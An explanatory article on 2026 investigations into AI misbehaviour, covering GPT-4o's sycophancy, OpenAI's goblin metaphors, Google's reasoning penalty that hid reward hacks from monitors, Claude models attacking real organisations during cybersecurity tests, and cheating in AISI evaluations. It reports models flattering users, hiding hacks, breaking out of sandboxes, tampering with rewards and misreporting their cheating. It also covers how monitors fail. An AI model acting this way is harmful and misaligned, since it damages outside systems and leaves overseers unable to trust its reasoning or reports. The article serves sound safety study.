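When a finished model misbehaves, its developer has to work backwards from the odd answers to the reward, data or setting that caused them. Companies have published a few of these investigations in enough detail to follow. Ordinary users encountered GPT-4o's flattery and the mentions of goblins in OpenAI models' answers. The other cases come from training runs and safety tests, though some of those tests did damage outside the laboratory.

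### GPT-4o's flattery

The GPT-4o update of 24 and 25 April 2025 combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores a correct warning about ibuprofen one point above a reply that simply agrees with the user, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeable reply two points above the warning.

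| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Warning's lead over the agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If two changes each shift a tenth of the weight, the warning still scores higher than the agreeable reply after either change alone, but the agreeable reply scores higher after both. Training then pushes the model towards the agreeable reply, and a developer who tests the changes one at a time will not predict this.

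OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not turned any of this work into a release test. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly flagged. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' concerns and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

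Human judgments therefore supported both sides of the decision. The users outnumbered the people on the other side, but similar ratings had already helped to train the model, so the users' approval was not independent evidence.

OpenAI now thinks it should have paid more attention to the testers, though that is easier to see in hindsight. It doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how strong a warning "slightly off" was.

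OpenAI staff monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend after the release. By Sunday they had seen that the model was not only flattering people but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

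OpenAI explained the cause within a week of the release, in what it calls an early assessment. It has not reported retraining the model with one change left out, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the flattery came from the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

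OpenAI's fixes were mostly to how it decides whether to release a model. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' opinions and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give feedback, and to publish fuller release notes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

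### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much sillier failure and traces it much further. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful, enthusiastic and alert to the strangeness of the world. OpenAI trained it with a reward for that style, but the reward unintentionally also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

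OpenAI's evaluations and training measurements gave no clear sign of trouble. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a labeler comparing two replies might well prefer the one that has it. Only someone who read many answers would notice how often such creatures came up. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, which is understandable because a very rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

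The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and both users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. An internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. The instruction to be playful explained some of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

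Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This explained why the words appeared in Nerdy answers, but did not explain why other users were seeing them too.

OpenAI then tracked the words during training, in answers given with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups, although only the Nerdy answers received the reward. For example, if mentions in Nerdy answers doubled from 40 to 80 per 10,000 answers, mentions in other answers might double from 0.5 to 1. The habit had spread to answers where it was not rewarded, much as models trained on insecure code in the fine-tuning experiments also behaved badly on other subjects.

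Reused answers probably made the problem worse, because one model's answer that mentions goblins can become a fine-tuning example for the next model. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those mentions were legitimate. Finding the words in the data doesn't show how much they contributed to the problem, and OpenAI gives no figure.

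OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training examples that contained creature words. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, and the reward still affected that model, even though it had applied to only about one response in 40. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words.

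Mentions of goblins are easy to search for. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, that behaviour could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to detect because there would be no distinctive word to count.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of other AI models, to look for reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, to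 estimate the effect of such training.

During the run, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, so a developer who counted only those words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

As a rough estimate, if the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that didn't appear in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those that did fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would therefore have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

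Google also examined a comparable run from after it stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty. The hacking words stayed about as frequent throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The passage that Cheng quotes doesn't say who first noticed the penalty's effect on the reasoning, or how, so the case isn't evidence for either human reviewers or automatic monitoring. Dragan and Popa use it to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

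Like Google, Anthropic made this mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of Anthropic's runs had accidentally trained on written reasoning. The company traced the problem to several wrong settings in the software that runs its practice tasks. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to those tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it added technical barriers against the same error. Anthropic gives no figures for how the accidental training affected its models.

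### Claude in real computer systems

The Claude incidents of 2026 began when Anthropic was testing how well its models could break into simulated computer systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the tests. Four Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All four were running without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic adds to released models.

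Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company discovered the incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it initially managed to contact had noticed nothing.

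In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library's automatic security system removed it after roughly an hour, but 15 real computer systems had already installed it. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the incident yet, and nobody connected the package with an AI test.

Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. A scan of them revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per record, one person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review them.

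The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search with an independent 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. AI searches had also helped to find these four originally, so AI may recognise them more easily than any that remain unfound.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. Its tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the rules. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

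The company's explanation of the incidents changed between July and September. At first it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. Researchers then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

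Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account of them.

Anthropic tested its monitors on the three original incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But the monitors that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real, the same mistake as in the July report. Adding a human reviewer would not have helped much if the reviewer had trusted the same text.

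Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the incidents in its models' training and didn't find one. It suspects that practice tasks that reward cheating contributed. To test their effect, researchers trained a Claude model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor any of several public models behaved as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause this kind of behaviour in large doses, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the incidents.

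After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, added the live monitors and asked outside testers to state clearly what a model may and may not attack. It also added tests based on the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

### Cheating in government tests

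The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cases where models cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations without being told to. In these tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking the rules or going beyond the task, for example by searching the internet for a solution.

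Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than ability. AISI didn't trace the cheating to any particular reward or dataset.

An AI monitor that read the full record of each run found most of the detected cases. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. Staff then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the rates as minimums.

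AISI accidentally made one test impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure. This triggered a security alert, which drew attention to the attempt. It did no damage, but it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Some of it went unmentioned because one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, chooses how much reasoning to write and often wrote none for the step in question. So a mistake like Google's isn't always the cause when reasoning omits cheating.

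AISI strengthened its own security after the alarm. It also has people review the records behind every capability result it publishes, so that a model doesn't get credit for an answer it looked up. Only the developers can train the models to cheat less, and they seem to be making progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. AISI's July rates are therefore probably too high for those models.

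Old test records can contain cheating that nobody noticed at the time. The US government's CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations. It found several cases in which models had cheated on coding and cybersecurity tests, including by looking up published answers online, so their recorded success overstated their ability.

Some incidents have causes other than open connections and impossible tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. Claude Mythos 5 was involved, and as of September, Anthropic had not yet published its own assessment of those runs.

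### Who noticed, and who acted

| Case | Probable cause | What gave no warning | Who or what noticed first | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Thumbs reward combined with other changes | Offline evaluations and A/B test | Expert testers, vaguely, then users and staff | Restored the old version, added sycophancy tests |
| Goblins | Reward for a playful style | Evaluations and training measurements | Users and staff | Removed the reward, filtered the data |
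| Google's training run | Penalty on written reasoning | A count of hacking words would have looked better | Unknown | Kept the reasoning away from the penalty |
| Claude in real systems | Open connection, biased reasoning and recklessness | Tests before release | AI search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Live monitors, clearer limits, new tests |
| Cheating in AISI's tests | Unclear, probably training methods | Models' own reports were unreliable | AI monitor, and a security alarm in one case | Tighter security, human review of records |

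People were best at noticing problems that no one had defined in advance. No one at OpenAI had a test for goblins or a clear description of what was wrong with GPT-4o, but testers, users and employees could tell that something was odd. Automatic review was most useful when someone already knew what to look for but had too many records to read. The two methods worked well together in the goblin case, where a person chose the word to count and used software to trace it through the training data.

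OpenAI's main lesson from GPT-4o was to take testers more seriously when their judgments conflict with the metrics. Human judgment is not always more reliable than automated checks, however. In 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitors correctly flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them, and a reviewer had to rule on every flag. When it examined the whole collection in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken instructions or ways to cheat. Under that pressure, calling a flag a false alarm is an easy way to clear it. Anthropic is now tightening the conditions for dismissing flags this way.

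At both companies, people received a correct warning and decided not to act on it. OpenAI's decision-makers discounted a human warning because the measurements looked good, and Anthropic's reviewers discounted an automatic one because they thought it was a false alarm. More testers or better monitors would not fix this unless the companies also changed who can overrule a warning and what evidence they need to do so.

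Anthropic acted on a warning in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the practice tasks. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a program spotted the notes first.

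### Failures that never become case reports

Failures like the one in February usually go unpublished because they never reach users. This makes published cases a poor guide to how often people and software catch problems. Suppose a company's models develop 100 faults. Automatic checks catch 80 during training, and staff fix them without announcing anything. Users and employees notice ten of the other 20, and the company writes about five of those. Every published case would be a fault that people caught, although software caught eight times as many. The published cases would also leave out the ten faults that nobody noticed.

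Outside pressure also affects what gets published, and when. Google confirmed in September 2026 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, but only after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). Anthropic began its search for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Otherwise, Anthropic might have found its own incidents much later or not at all. A company that publishes many failures may simply be searching harder than its competitors.

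Some properties of a model go unnoticed because nobody has a way to measure them yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide things from a monitor. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist.

The companies' explanations are also less certain than their accounts of what happened. Each company investigated its own model with data that outsiders can't see, and had an interest in the answer. In its first report, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, but it revised that view within two months. OpenAI has published nothing comparable on GPT-4o's sycophancy since its early assessment. Its goblin investigation is more convincing because the company compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the habit during training.

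Two teams can estimate how many failures remain undiscovered by searching the same records separately and then comparing their lists. If one team finds 30 incidents, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. The teams have found 35 between them, so about five remain. Wildlife researchers use the same calculation to estimate animal populations.

METR could try something like this in its investigation of the Claude incidents. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to staff and records, including records from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. The estimate would be right only if METR's search and Anthropic's miss different incidents. If METR used an AI search similar to Anthropic's, both would probably miss the same incidents, and the estimate of undiscovered ones would be too low.
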